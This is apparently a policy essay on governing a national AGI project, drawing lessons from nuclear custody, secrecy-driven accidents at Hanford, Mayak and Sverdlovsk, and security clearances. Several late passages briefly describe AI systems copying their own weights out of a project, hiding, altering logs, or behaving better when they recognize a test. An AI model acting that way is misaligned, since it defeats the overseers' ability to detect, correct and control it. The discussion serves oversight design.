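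Congress also created a category of secret information called "restricted data." It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons," along with data on producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission decided publication was safe. The definition does not depend on where the information came from, so lawyers call it "born secret." A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any government documents, would have created restricted data. The government has tested this doctrine in court only once. In 1979 it sued *The Progressive* magazine over an article about the hydrogen bomb that the writer had compiled from public sources. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the case ended inconclusively.

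The secrecy rules also shut out Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Britain developed its own, and Britain and the United States did not resume sharing nuclear research until 1958. Aschenbrenner wanted democratic allies to join an American AGI project, but a similar secrecy law could turn those allies into competitors.

### How the military got the bombs

At first, the commission kept all the weapons. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in 1947 it had enough material for 13 bombs, none of them ready to use. Officials argued that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, also thought the military was far too eager to use them.

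The military wanted atomic weapons under its own control. In the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting secretary complained that dividing responsibility for the stockpile between two agencies made the armed forces less ready. He also argued that atomic weapons were basically like other weapons and that commanders had to integrate them fully with their other forces.

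A series of decisions settled the dispute. In June 1950, Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training. The following April, he transferred a small number of complete weapons without first consulting the Atomic Energy Commission. He feared that Chinese and Soviet forces would drive the United States out of Korea, according to a history by Y-12, the government's plant at Oak Ridge. President Eisenhower handed over many more. From 1956, military commanders could trigger an automatic transfer of the rest by declaring an emergency, and the commission and the Department of Defense agreed that the president would be told after the transfer had begun.

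In 1961 the White House aide Sam Belk forwarded a paper reporting that the Atomic Energy Commission held less than 10% of the nuclear stockpile (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). The commission had worried that using real weapons in military exercises might cause an accidental nuclear explosion, and had recommended dummies instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the weapons were safe enough and that troops needed to train with them. In November 1960 Eisenhower approved the military's plan, which required reports to the commission. The commission could still raise concerns, but it no longer held most of the weapons and could not insist on changes.

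Wellerstein gives several reasons for the shift. The Soviet Union had the bomb, so speed mattered more. Later commissioners resisted less than Lilienthal had. Newer bombs also had sealed cores, which civilians could not easily store separately, but he points out that engineers could have kept the cores separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not prevent an arms race. The stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 18,000 while Eisenhower was president. Civilian control did not protect dissenters either, since the AEC itself revoked Oppenheimer's clearance. Wellerstein still suspects that treating the bomb as special in the early years prevented a disaster. This is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns wars that did not happen.

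Today the military owns the weapons. Civilian control has kept generals from deciding whether to use them, but the president alone can order their use. Gibbons notes that some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use them first, so that more than one person would have to agree.

### Promoting and regulating at once

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power plants. It told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety, according to the NRC's *Our History*. The commission therefore had to protect the public without making rules so strict that they held the industry back.

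During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety and the location of plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By 1974, even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate research agency took over most of the AEC's other work, including the national laboratories. That agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

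The NRC regulates only civilian nuclear activities. Congress left weapons plants under the agency responsible for making the weapons. These plants included Hanford, whose radioactive releases the government had hidden from people living nearby.

A national AGI project would have this conflict from its first day if the director responsible for delivering a working system also judged the tests that could delay it. The nuclear industry took 20 years to get a separate regulator. An AGI project could have one from the start, perhaps the board with binding authority that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, but Congress would have to create it before the project was well under way.

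### Which agency could run an AGI project

The main candidates are the Defense Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. They differ in what they could offer:

| | Defense Department | Energy Department | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Many users and buyers of AI | Scientists at the national laboratories | Would have to hire or borrow them |
| Security | Long experience with secrets and armed defense | Long experience guarding nuclear weapons designs | Would depend on other agencies at first |
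| Safety record | Mixed, with a tendency to put readiness first | Deep expertise, but a legacy of contamination from weapons plants | None |
| Incentive to deploy | Strong, since it would be a main user | Moderate, through its science and weapons work | Depends on the law that creates it |

The Energy Department has the best claim on technical grounds. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a scholar at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the department already has the laboratories and computers for a big AI research project. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* also cites its unique datasets and scientific instruments. But AIP reported that Darío Gil, a senior department official, has acknowledged a "massive" gap between the computing power that researchers could use and what the laboratories have. Gil was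 discussing the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, and a project to build AGI would need far more computing power.

None of the candidate agencies employs many people who have trained a frontier model. Those people work at private companies, so the agency would mostly supervise contractors at first. Harris and Harris had this arrangement in mind when they suggested the Energy Department as overseer. The department would need enough experts of its own to tell when a contractor's safety tests were poor, but far fewer than it would need to build the system.

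The work of the Energy and Defense Departments also overlaps, which makes the choice between them less stark. The Energy Department builds nuclear warheads, and 7 of its 26 Genesis challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. According to Skinner, the Pentagon said it was on track to spend more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 on the government's national science and technology challenges. One of its main projects is a computing system for biosecurity developed with Lawrence Livermore. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposal to give the Pentagon's AI office an "AGI Preparedness Initiative," but its stated purpose was to study and prepare for AGI.

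A new agency could have safety written into its purpose and would have no weapons program to favor, but it would be slow to set up. Seventeen months passed between Hiroshima and the day the AEC took over, even though it inherited the Manhattan Project's plants, contracts and workers. A new AI agency would inherit nothing comparable unless the government first acquired the laboratories. For a project with a lead of only a few months, using the Energy Department with an independent regulator looks more practical than creating a new agency to build AGI.

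### The case for each kind of control

People who want military control can make much the same argument that the acting defense secretary made about bombs. If one department trains the system, guards it and uses it, it doesn't have to negotiate with another agency in an emergency. For example, if Chinese hackers attacked the project's data center during a dangerous training run, a single commander could order the staff to stop the run while his own people fought off the attack. The military also knows how to build secure sites quickly and vet large numbers of people.

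These advantages are real, but they help most when the commander already knows what to do. Unity of command is less useful for discovering that a system is unsafe, because everyone who might raise the alarm works for the person who wants to use it. In the dispute over live weapons in exercises, for example, the Joint Chiefs did not think they were being reckless, but they were responsible for readiness and judged the safety features adequate.

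Supporters of civilian control in 1946 feared that the military would start an unthinking arms race, bypass democracy and drive away scientists. The fear about scientists may apply even more to AI, since the best researchers can earn a great deal at private companies and many would not want to work under military control. The arms race happened despite civilian control, so a civilian AGI agency might not prevent one either.

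The scientists also thought that other countries would cooperate only with a civilian program. This argument is weak for AGI because China would care whether the American military could use the system. A civilian agency that supplied the Pentagon with every new model would offer little reassurance.

The better argument for civilian control is that someone other than the system's main user would decide whether it was ready. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits because they came from a private company. That objection would not apply to an agency created by Congress and led by Senate-confirmed officials, so a civilian agency could refuse to hand over an unsafe model with a legitimacy that no company has. But it would need the president's support, and Truman and Eisenhower usually sided with the military when it asked for custody of more of the bombs.

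### What carries over to AI

Much of the 1946 law sets up offices and procedures that could work for AI with few changes. Congress could create a full-time civilian commission, give the military a committee with the right to appeal to the president, and require inspections of contractors. The Act also required the president to approve bomb production every year, which Congress could adapt by requiring approval for each training run above a certain size. Another section made any later treaty override the Act where the two conflicted. A similar clause would let an American project comply quickly with an agreement to stop.

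The commissioners might have less independence than in 1946, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from being fired. A president who wanted a model released could replace commissioners who objected.

The monopoly on fissionable material is much harder to copy. In 1946 the government had already built the important plants, so taking ownership cost it little. Compensating the private investors in today's AI laboratories could cost more than $1 trillion, based on the funding estimate in *Soft Nationalization*. Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, since they are physical and hard to make. Unlike plutonium, though, they are used by millions of ordinary businesses.

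A size limit would also work less well for AI than for nuclear facilities. The Act exempted facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb, and physics keeps that amount from falling very far. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A limit that covered every dangerous training run this year might miss some next year, so a commission would have to keep lowering it and bring more companies under its control each time.

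Civilian custody would probably also fail sooner than it did for bombs. A nuclear core can only be in one place, so the commission knew what it had handed over. Once a civilian agency gives the military a copy of a model's weights, the military can retrain the model. The agency could keep the weights and let the military use the model over a network, but commanders would worry about losing access in a war, as Emil Michael did about Claude. It may be more realistic to let the military hold approved copies and require the civilian agency's consent before anyone retrains them. Inspectors would then need access to the military's computers to check compliance.

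Congress should be most reluctant to copy the Act's rule on restricted data. The Manhattan Project had kept much of its work secret before the Act, but AI companies and universities have published a great deal of theirs, and Chinese researchers have read it. A law that made all new AI research "born secret" could not make that work secret again. It would also raise serious free-speech problems, because the research is often mathematics and computer code. Protecting model weights and a few specific techniques would be easier to justify. If the law also covered alignment research, a university scientist who found a flaw in the project's safety methods could be committing a crime by publishing it.

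## Accidents and concealment in secret weapons programs

The secrecy that protects weapon designs can also hide accidents from the people they harm. American and Soviet officials kept the following releases from the public for between 13 and about 40 years:

| Release | What escaped | What the public heard at the time | Officially disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, routine production, 1944–1947 | About 685,000 curies of iodine-131 | No warning | 1986 |
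| Hanford, "Green Run," December 1949 | About 7,800 curies of iodine-131 | No warning | 1986 |
| Mayak, waste explosion, September 1957 | About 20 million curies of mixed waste, a tenth of it beyond the site | No public account | 1989 |
| Sverdlovsk, anthrax, April 1979 | A few milligrams to nearly a gram of spores | That people had eaten bad meat | 1992 |

A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second. Some radioactive materials do much more harm than others, so the Hanford and Mayak figures can't be compared directly.

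### Hanford

To extract plutonium, workers at Hanford dissolved irradiated uranium fuel in acid. Radioactive iodine escaped from the acid and went up the plant's stacks. The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Radiation Dose Estimates from Hanford Radioactive Material Releases to the Air* (1994) estimates the release at nearly 730,000 curies between 1944 and 1951, including about 555,000 in 1945. Hanford had no filters for the iodine until 1948.

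Most people received their dose by drinking milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. Milk exposed them to 10 to 100 times as much radiation as breathing the air did, but scientists did not recognize this until the mid-1950s, so nobody tested the milk when releases were highest. At the worst location, an infant who drank milk from a backyard cow in 1945 would have received an estimated thyroid dose of 1,920 milligrays, with an uncertainty range of 450 to 8,240. A milligray measures the radiation energy that tissue absorbs.

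There is less evidence of illness than these doses might suggest. CDC (2002) reported on 3,440 people who had been young children during the releases and whose doses averaged 174 milligrays. It found about as much thyroid disease among those with low doses as among those with high ones. Only 19 of the 3,440 had thyroid cancer, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, so the study could have missed a small effect.

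Officials tried to keep local people from finding out. ACHRE's *What We Now Know*, a chapter from a presidential committee's report on radiation experiments, reports that General Groves refused to let DuPont hold a practice evacuation because it would reveal the project. In 1946, two security agents took a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, around nearby farms and introduced him as an Agriculture Department specialist. He pretended to be testing an instrument for measuring "health and vigor" while he measured the radioactivity in the animals' thyroids.

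The Green Run was deliberate. After the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Hanford normally let its fuel cool for 90 days or more before dissolving it, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days:

fraction remaining = 0.5^(days ÷ 8)

On the night of December 2, operators processed fuel that had cooled for 16 days. A quarter of its iodine would have remained, about 600 times as much as after 90 days. The operators also left off the scrubbers, which usually removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust.

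GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) reports that the Green Run's recorded release was about twice what planners had predicted. The weather was also worse than they had wanted, and the cloud stayed near the ground for days. ACHRE reports that contamination on plants temporarily reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock to eat permanently. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Yet the Green Run accounted for only about 1% of the iodine Hanford released in the 1940s, so routine production exposed people to far more radiation.

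### Mayak

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the first Soviet plutonium plant. It opened in 1948, and until 1953 its workers received average external doses of around 200 milligrays a year or more, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. A report for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency says construction was poor and prisoners did much of the work, including highly technical procedures.

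The plant also discharged liquid waste into the Techa River, which nearby villages used for drinking water. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at about 2.7 million curies and the number of villagers exposed at more than 30,000. Nearly all of the waste entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. The authorities banned the use of river water in Metlino, 7 km downstream, in August 1951, but the other villages did not get wells until 1953 and 1954.

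On September 29, 1957, a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. *Consequences of the radiation accident at the Mayak production association in 1957* (Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues, 2017) estimates that about 2 million of the 20 million curies spread beyond the site. The explosion caused no immediate casualties. But residents of the most contaminated settlements received external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, even though the authorities moved them within ten days. A dose of about 1,000 milligrays, received all at once, can cause radiation sickness. Residents of other settlements 35 to 55 km away waited up to 250 days for evacuation.

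Outsiders did find out about the explosion. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned it in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. Medvedev then found supporting evidence in Soviet ecology papers on contaminated lakes and wildlife, which didn't explain the source of the radioactivity. The CIA also had reports of the accident but had kept them secret. Soviet scientists finally described the medical consequences at a Vienna conference in November 1989, in *Medical Consequences of the Radiation Accident in the Southern Urals in 1957* (Buldakov, Demin et al., 1990).

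### Reconstructing the Sverdlovsk release

People in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began falling ill with anthrax on April 4, 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city, but could not prove it from a distance. When Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, the biologist Matthew Meselson and three of his later coauthors found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

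Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues got into Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) explains that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and they asked relatives where the victims had lived and worked.

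The investigators had home and workplace locations for 66 patients, including some survivors. They mapped where each person had probably been during the day in the week of April 2, placing most workers at their jobs and pensioners at home. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three of the other nine patients lived in the strip. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

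Five of the patients usually lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes next to Compound 19 that week. The classes began on Monday, April 2, so these men could not have caught anthrax there earlier. Meselson and colleagues then checked wind reports from the city's airport, which an archive in Colorado had kept. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2. Winds from that direction made up less than 2% of the reports for the rest of April.

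One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill close to the laboratory than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered it with a model of how a cloud disperses. In the model, the dose along the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 meters and 3 km downwind. But the cloud widened and reached more people, so the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4. Victims 3 km away were therefore consistent with a leak.

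At least 66 people died, and concealment probably added to the toll. The military did not notify civilian authorities, according to Dawn, and local laboratories did not confirm anthrax until April 11. The most common incubation period was 9 to 10 days, so if the military had warned the city on April 2, doctors could have started antibiotics before most of the victims felt ill. Instead, the city burned meat at highway checkpoints and put up posters about uninspected meat. Health workers did eventually give antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinate tens of thousands of people.

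The investigation succeeded because the KGB, which had taken the hospital records, did not control the graves, the families' memories or the weather reports. Even so, the proof came 15 years after the release and depended on a new government letting the investigators in. In May 1992, a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Another Russian official then disputed this. Meselson and colleagues could not establish why the spores escaped, but a former senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons program told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

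### How secrecy contributed

Production deadlines explain much of the contamination from the plutonium plants. Hanford released most of its iodine while rushing to make the first bombs, and Mayak was rushing to catch up. Deadlines were less of a factor at Sverdlovsk, where the cause was a forgotten filter, a mistake that could have happened in any laboratory.

Safety officers also worked for the organizations they were supposed to restrain. Even so, GAO found that at Hanford the contractor's own safety division decided from day to day when fuel could be processed. One of its scientists, Jack Healy, recalled approving the Green Run himself despite the weather, while another official remembered the Air Force making the decision. Either way, nobody outside the program could object on behalf of the people downwind.

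A weapons program's safety committee can be led by someone who wants the weapon built. From 1949 to 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over its Dugway test site in Utah to develop a radiological weapon. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the panel responsible for public safety, was a strong advocate of the weapon. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) thought the panel as a whole behaved responsibly, but Hamilton wanted to go ahead with a much larger test even after he had pointed out "hot spots" at the site.

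Secrecy also made it harder for one site to learn from another. Hanford and the other American plants operated largely on their own until the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947. The commission's working group on air pollution from all the plants first met in mid-1948, after Hanford had released more than 90% of its iodine. At Oak Ridge, secrecy kept workers from knowing that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. Hanford and Mayak both stored liquid waste in underground tanks, but Hanford's engineers received no official account of the explosion at Mayak until 1989.

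Finally, once information is secret, officials can withhold it to avoid embarrassment. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Officials worried that figures on the contamination could reveal how much plutonium the plant made, which was a real military secret, but they also worried about public relations. They published no figures and gave no warning about the fish until many years later. ACHRE points out that officials can sometimes tell people about a danger without revealing the purpose or technical details of the work that causes it.

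### Would openness have prevented this?

Companies in open private industries hide accidents too. In 1959 a doctor at the Japanese chemical company Chisso fed the factory's wastewater to a cat, which developed the same disease that was crippling people around Minamata Bay. Chisso kept the result secret and went on discharging mercury until 1968. Researchers at Kumamoto University still named mercury as the likely cause in 1959, because they could examine patients and sample the bay without a security clearance, but their finding didn't make the company or the government act.

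Hanford, Mayak and Sverdlovsk are well known because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often secret programs have accidents. Successful concealment would also make any count too low. Comparing Hanford's releases over time is more useful. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers decided that wartime risks were no longer justified, and by 1949 daily iodine emissions had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. Hanford was still secret, so secrecy alone did not cause the earlier releases. But annual releases then rose from 5,400 curies in 1950 to 27,000 in 1951, while Hanford was expanding for the Cold War.

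### The naval reactor program

The US naval reactor program is the best counterexample. It has put reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers since the 1950s, and much of its work is classified. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, but has not attributed either loss to a reactor accident. The Soviet navy also worked in secret, with much worse results. In July 1961 a reactor cooling system failed on the submarine K-19. The reactor had no backup cooling system, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks of improvising one.

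Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American program until 1982, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. He was responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, so he could not blame someone else for a weakness that appeared years later. His successors serve eight-year terms for much the same reason. Rickover personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. He placed representatives at shipyards and contractors' plants who reported directly to him, and required ships' captains to write to him about problems. He could therefore learn of problems without going through the managers responsible for them.

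Rickover's engineers ran a full-size prototype reactor on land before the first nuclear submarine went to sea. The program then operated many similar reactors for decades, which gave it plenty of chances to learn from small mistakes.

A committee of outside civilian experts also reviewed the program's reactor designs, and in 1991 congressional auditors inspected its laboratories and found no significant deficiencies. But Rickover combined production and safety in one office, the same conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. His success suggests that this arrangement can work under a demanding leader who stays for decades, but a government can't count on finding one.

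### What carries over to an AGI project

An AGI project could copy several of Rickover's practices. Its director could serve a long fixed term, and safety staff at each data center could report directly to officials above the center's managers. The naval program's experience would be harder to copy. Naval engineers understood the physics of a reactor and could test one on land under realistic conditions, whereas AI researchers can't be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well in use.

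Correcting mistakes later might also be impossible. Hanford took several years to control its releases, and each release of iodine-131 had almost entirely decayed within about 80 days. If an AI system copied its weights to computers outside the project, the copies would not decay, and they could make more copies. In the extreme case that Barnett and Scher fear, people would have no later chance to regain control.

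This makes a quick warning more valuable than it was at Sverdlovsk. Data center operators could look for the copies and shut them down, but only if the project told them what to look for. Like the officials at Hanford, a director might hesitate because the warning could help an enemy and would embarrass the project. It would be safer to decide in advance which incidents the project must report to outsiders, and how soon, so that nobody has to weigh these concerns during an emergency.

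Outsiders would also have less evidence than Meselson did. An escaped AI might leave no graves or dead livestock, at least at first. OpenAI's agents drew attention in July because they attacked another company, but a system that only hid might not. Most of the evidence would be in the project's own logs, where a dishonest manager, or the system itself, could alter it. The project could protect that evidence by sending copies of its logs in real time to an agency outside the director's control.

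## Clearances, citizenship rules and compartmentalization

An outside agency would need people who understood the project's logs to check them, and it would be hiring from the same small group of alignment researchers as the project. If the work were classified, many of those researchers would be ineligible because they are not US citizens. The rest could wait months for a security clearance, and would then work under rules that limited what they could tell their colleagues.

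### What a researcher would have to do

The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. A researcher who needed a clearance would fill in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators would check the answers, and officials would then decide whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. Even a cleared researcher may see only the information the job requires.

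The most sensitive work would probably take place in rooms built to resist eavesdropping, where staff can't bring phones or use the open internet. An alignment researcher at a company can read a new paper and try its code on a model the same day, but in a secure room someone would first have to approve the code and bring it in.

Staff with access to the most sensitive material usually agree that, even after they leave, they will submit related writing for review before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no secrets.

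### How long clearances take

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. A contractor's employee who applies for a first Top Secret clearance waits an average of 243 days, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Opening the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days.

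Other official figures are lower, but 243 days is the better guide for the staff of a private laboratory. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gives government-wide averages of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases and include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out. The council also reports that DCSA cut its Top Secret-level investigations from 157 days to 60, but this covers only one of the three stages and, again, only the fastest 90% of cases.

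The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting can begin their jobs after a preliminary decision, before vetting is complete, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A president could also have AI researchers vetted first. But permission to start a job does not necessarily include access to its most secret material. The laboratory would also need approval, because regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, bar a contractor's employees from seeing classified information until the government has cleared the company.

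At the average processing speed, getting security clearances for a laboratory's staff would take longer than the six-month pause for safety work that Aschenbrenner proposed. A government that waited for a crisis before starting the clearance process could lose much of its lead before its alignment researchers were allowed to read classified material.

### The citizenship rule

ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains that an executive order limits clearances to US citizens, which excludes green card holders. Naturalized citizens qualify, but officials weigh close ties abroad, so a researcher with parents in China could face a longer investigation or a refusal.

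DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes one narrow exception to the citizenship requirement, a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see information up to the Secret level for one specific project. It ends with the project, and the government treats any access outside its scope as a security breach. A Defense Department checklist copied by ATO Pathways allows it only for people with a rare and urgently needed skill, and only when no citizen who has or could get a clearance is available. Applicants get no interim access. If a national project classified its model weights as Top Secret, a researcher with this authorization could not work on them.

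Nationality rules can be disruptive, as a brief episode in June 2026 showed. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reported that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department exempted those employees from the rule for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30.

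### An estimate for a team of 100

No leading laboratory publishes the share of its researchers who are not citizens. The closest figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security. As of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. This overstates the share of non-citizens because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who had studied abroad.

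Other evidence supports this but doesn't establish the number. International students earned nearly 60% of AI-related doctorates at American universities over the past decade, according to the University of Virginia's National Security Policy Center (2026). The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven of them were born in China.

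Suppose an alignment team has 100 people, 70 of them foreign-born or foreign-educated. The table shows three possibilities for how many are non-citizens. It assumes that every citizen applies on the first day, waits 243 days and passes, and that nobody does classified work before then. A person-year is one person's work for a year.

| Non-citizens | Staff eligible for Top Secret | Classified work in the first year | Classified work in each later year |
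|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 70 | 100 | 33 person-years | 100 person-years |
| Half of the 70 | 65 | 22 person-years | 65 person-years |
| All of the 70 | 30 | 10 person-years | 30 person-years |

The middle row shows an assumed case. In that case, the team would do about a fifth of its normal work in the first year if all of it were classified. Clearance delays would cause most of the loss at first, and the government could reduce them by processing applications before the project began. The citizenship rule would still exclude 35 people from the team in each later year.

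The loss could be smaller if the team had useful unclassified work to do while it waited, or larger if some citizens refused to work under these conditions. If one in five of the 65 refused, 52 would remain. Losing the only person who understood a particular method would do more harm than losing people at random. Hiring replacements would be difficult because few people have done alignment research on frontier models, and any citizens the project hired would need clearances too.

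### What compartmentalization would do to the research

Compartmentalization restricts each worker to the information their task requires. In alignment research, it's hard to say in advance what information that will be. Someone investigating why a model lies may need the training data to see whether training rewarded lying, the weights to see what happens inside the model, and other teams' records to see whether the same thing has happened before.

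Suppose one team discovers that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Another team using similar tests to decide whether the model is safe to deploy needs to know this immediately. A manager who has never worked on testing might not see why the second team needs that result.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes nearly the opposite of strict compartmentalization. Each approach to alignment would have its own team, because nobody knows which will work, but the teams would meet regularly to discuss results. The safety, compliance and risk-monitoring teams would also share information often, for example in weekly meetings.

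The field has also relied on criticism from outsiders. Academic researchers developed and published CCS, one of the methods that Aschenbrenner hoped would lead to an AI lie detector. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind added one of two random words to the end of each question and found that CCS often learned to detect which word they had added instead of whether an answer was true. A classified project might have found the same flaw, but only if it had cleared someone who thought to look for it.

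### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project shows how compartmentalization can create a safety problem. Most of the workers enriching uranium at Oak Ridge did not know what it was for. Emilio Segrè, a physicist who led a group at Los Alamos, visited and saw them moving containers of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the enriched uranium in the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

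The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and thought smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium nuclei, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill people nearby, although the solution would not explode like a bomb.

Los Alamos worked out safe quantities of enriched uranium and sent Richard Feynman to explain them at the Oak Ridge plant. In a 1975 lecture, Feynman recalled that Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff understood how the danger arose. The officer in charge agreed to let Feynman tell the staff, and engineers then redesigned parts of the plant. Feynman may have embellished the story, but the hazard was real. In 1958, enriched uranium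 solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to high doses of radiation.

An AGI project could repeat this mistake. Data center technicians who did not know that a model had tried to copy itself might dismiss strange network traffic as a fault.

Los Alamos was much more open internally. Groves wanted people to know only what their jobs required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientific staff talk across groups and attend a weekly colloquium. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors fissioned spontaneously too often for the simple gun design the laboratory had planned. By August Oppenheimer had reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a harder design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium. Openness was one reason the laboratory responded so quickly, because people who had followed each other's work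 could change direction more easily.

Los Alamos also depended on immigrants. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year after Italy declared war on the United States. He and Segrè became US citizens in 1944. Under today's rules, neither could have had Top Secret access before then.

The Klaus Fuchs case shows that vetted citizens can still be spies. He was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933, became a British citizen in 1942 and arrived at Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. The Americans relied on British vetting, which had missed or discounted his politics. He worked on implosion and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets tested a close copy in 1949, perhaps a year or two sooner than they could have without him.

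The Los Alamos colloquium helped Fuchs learn about other people's work, but stricter compartments would not have hidden implosion from someone hired to work on it. A citizenship rule would have excluded him, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were born in America and also passed secrets from there. The project's security failed in part because officials did not investigate people well enough, whatever their citizenship.

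### The case for strict rules

AI laboratories have good reason to worry about spies. Harris and Harris say a large fraction of frontier researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing uses people's family and financial ties to China to obtain intelligence. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

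That October, the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI whom prosecutors accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reported that he pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors charged him under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, so the case is weak evidence of foreign espionage and better evidence that a trusted employee can get past a company's security.

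A single spy could also do more damage than Fuchs did, because a rival could use stolen weights almost immediately. Alignment researchers would be valuable recruits for a rival because they need unusually wide access. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an insider might also sabotage the project while claiming to be worried about safety.

Limiting the number of people with access reduces the risk of espionage even if they are all citizens. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a spy in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one spy that year is about 10% among 100 people and 63% among 1,000. These figures are illustrative, but they are a stronger argument for compartments than for a citizenship rule. Harris and Harris themselves warn that Beijing also recruits US citizens.

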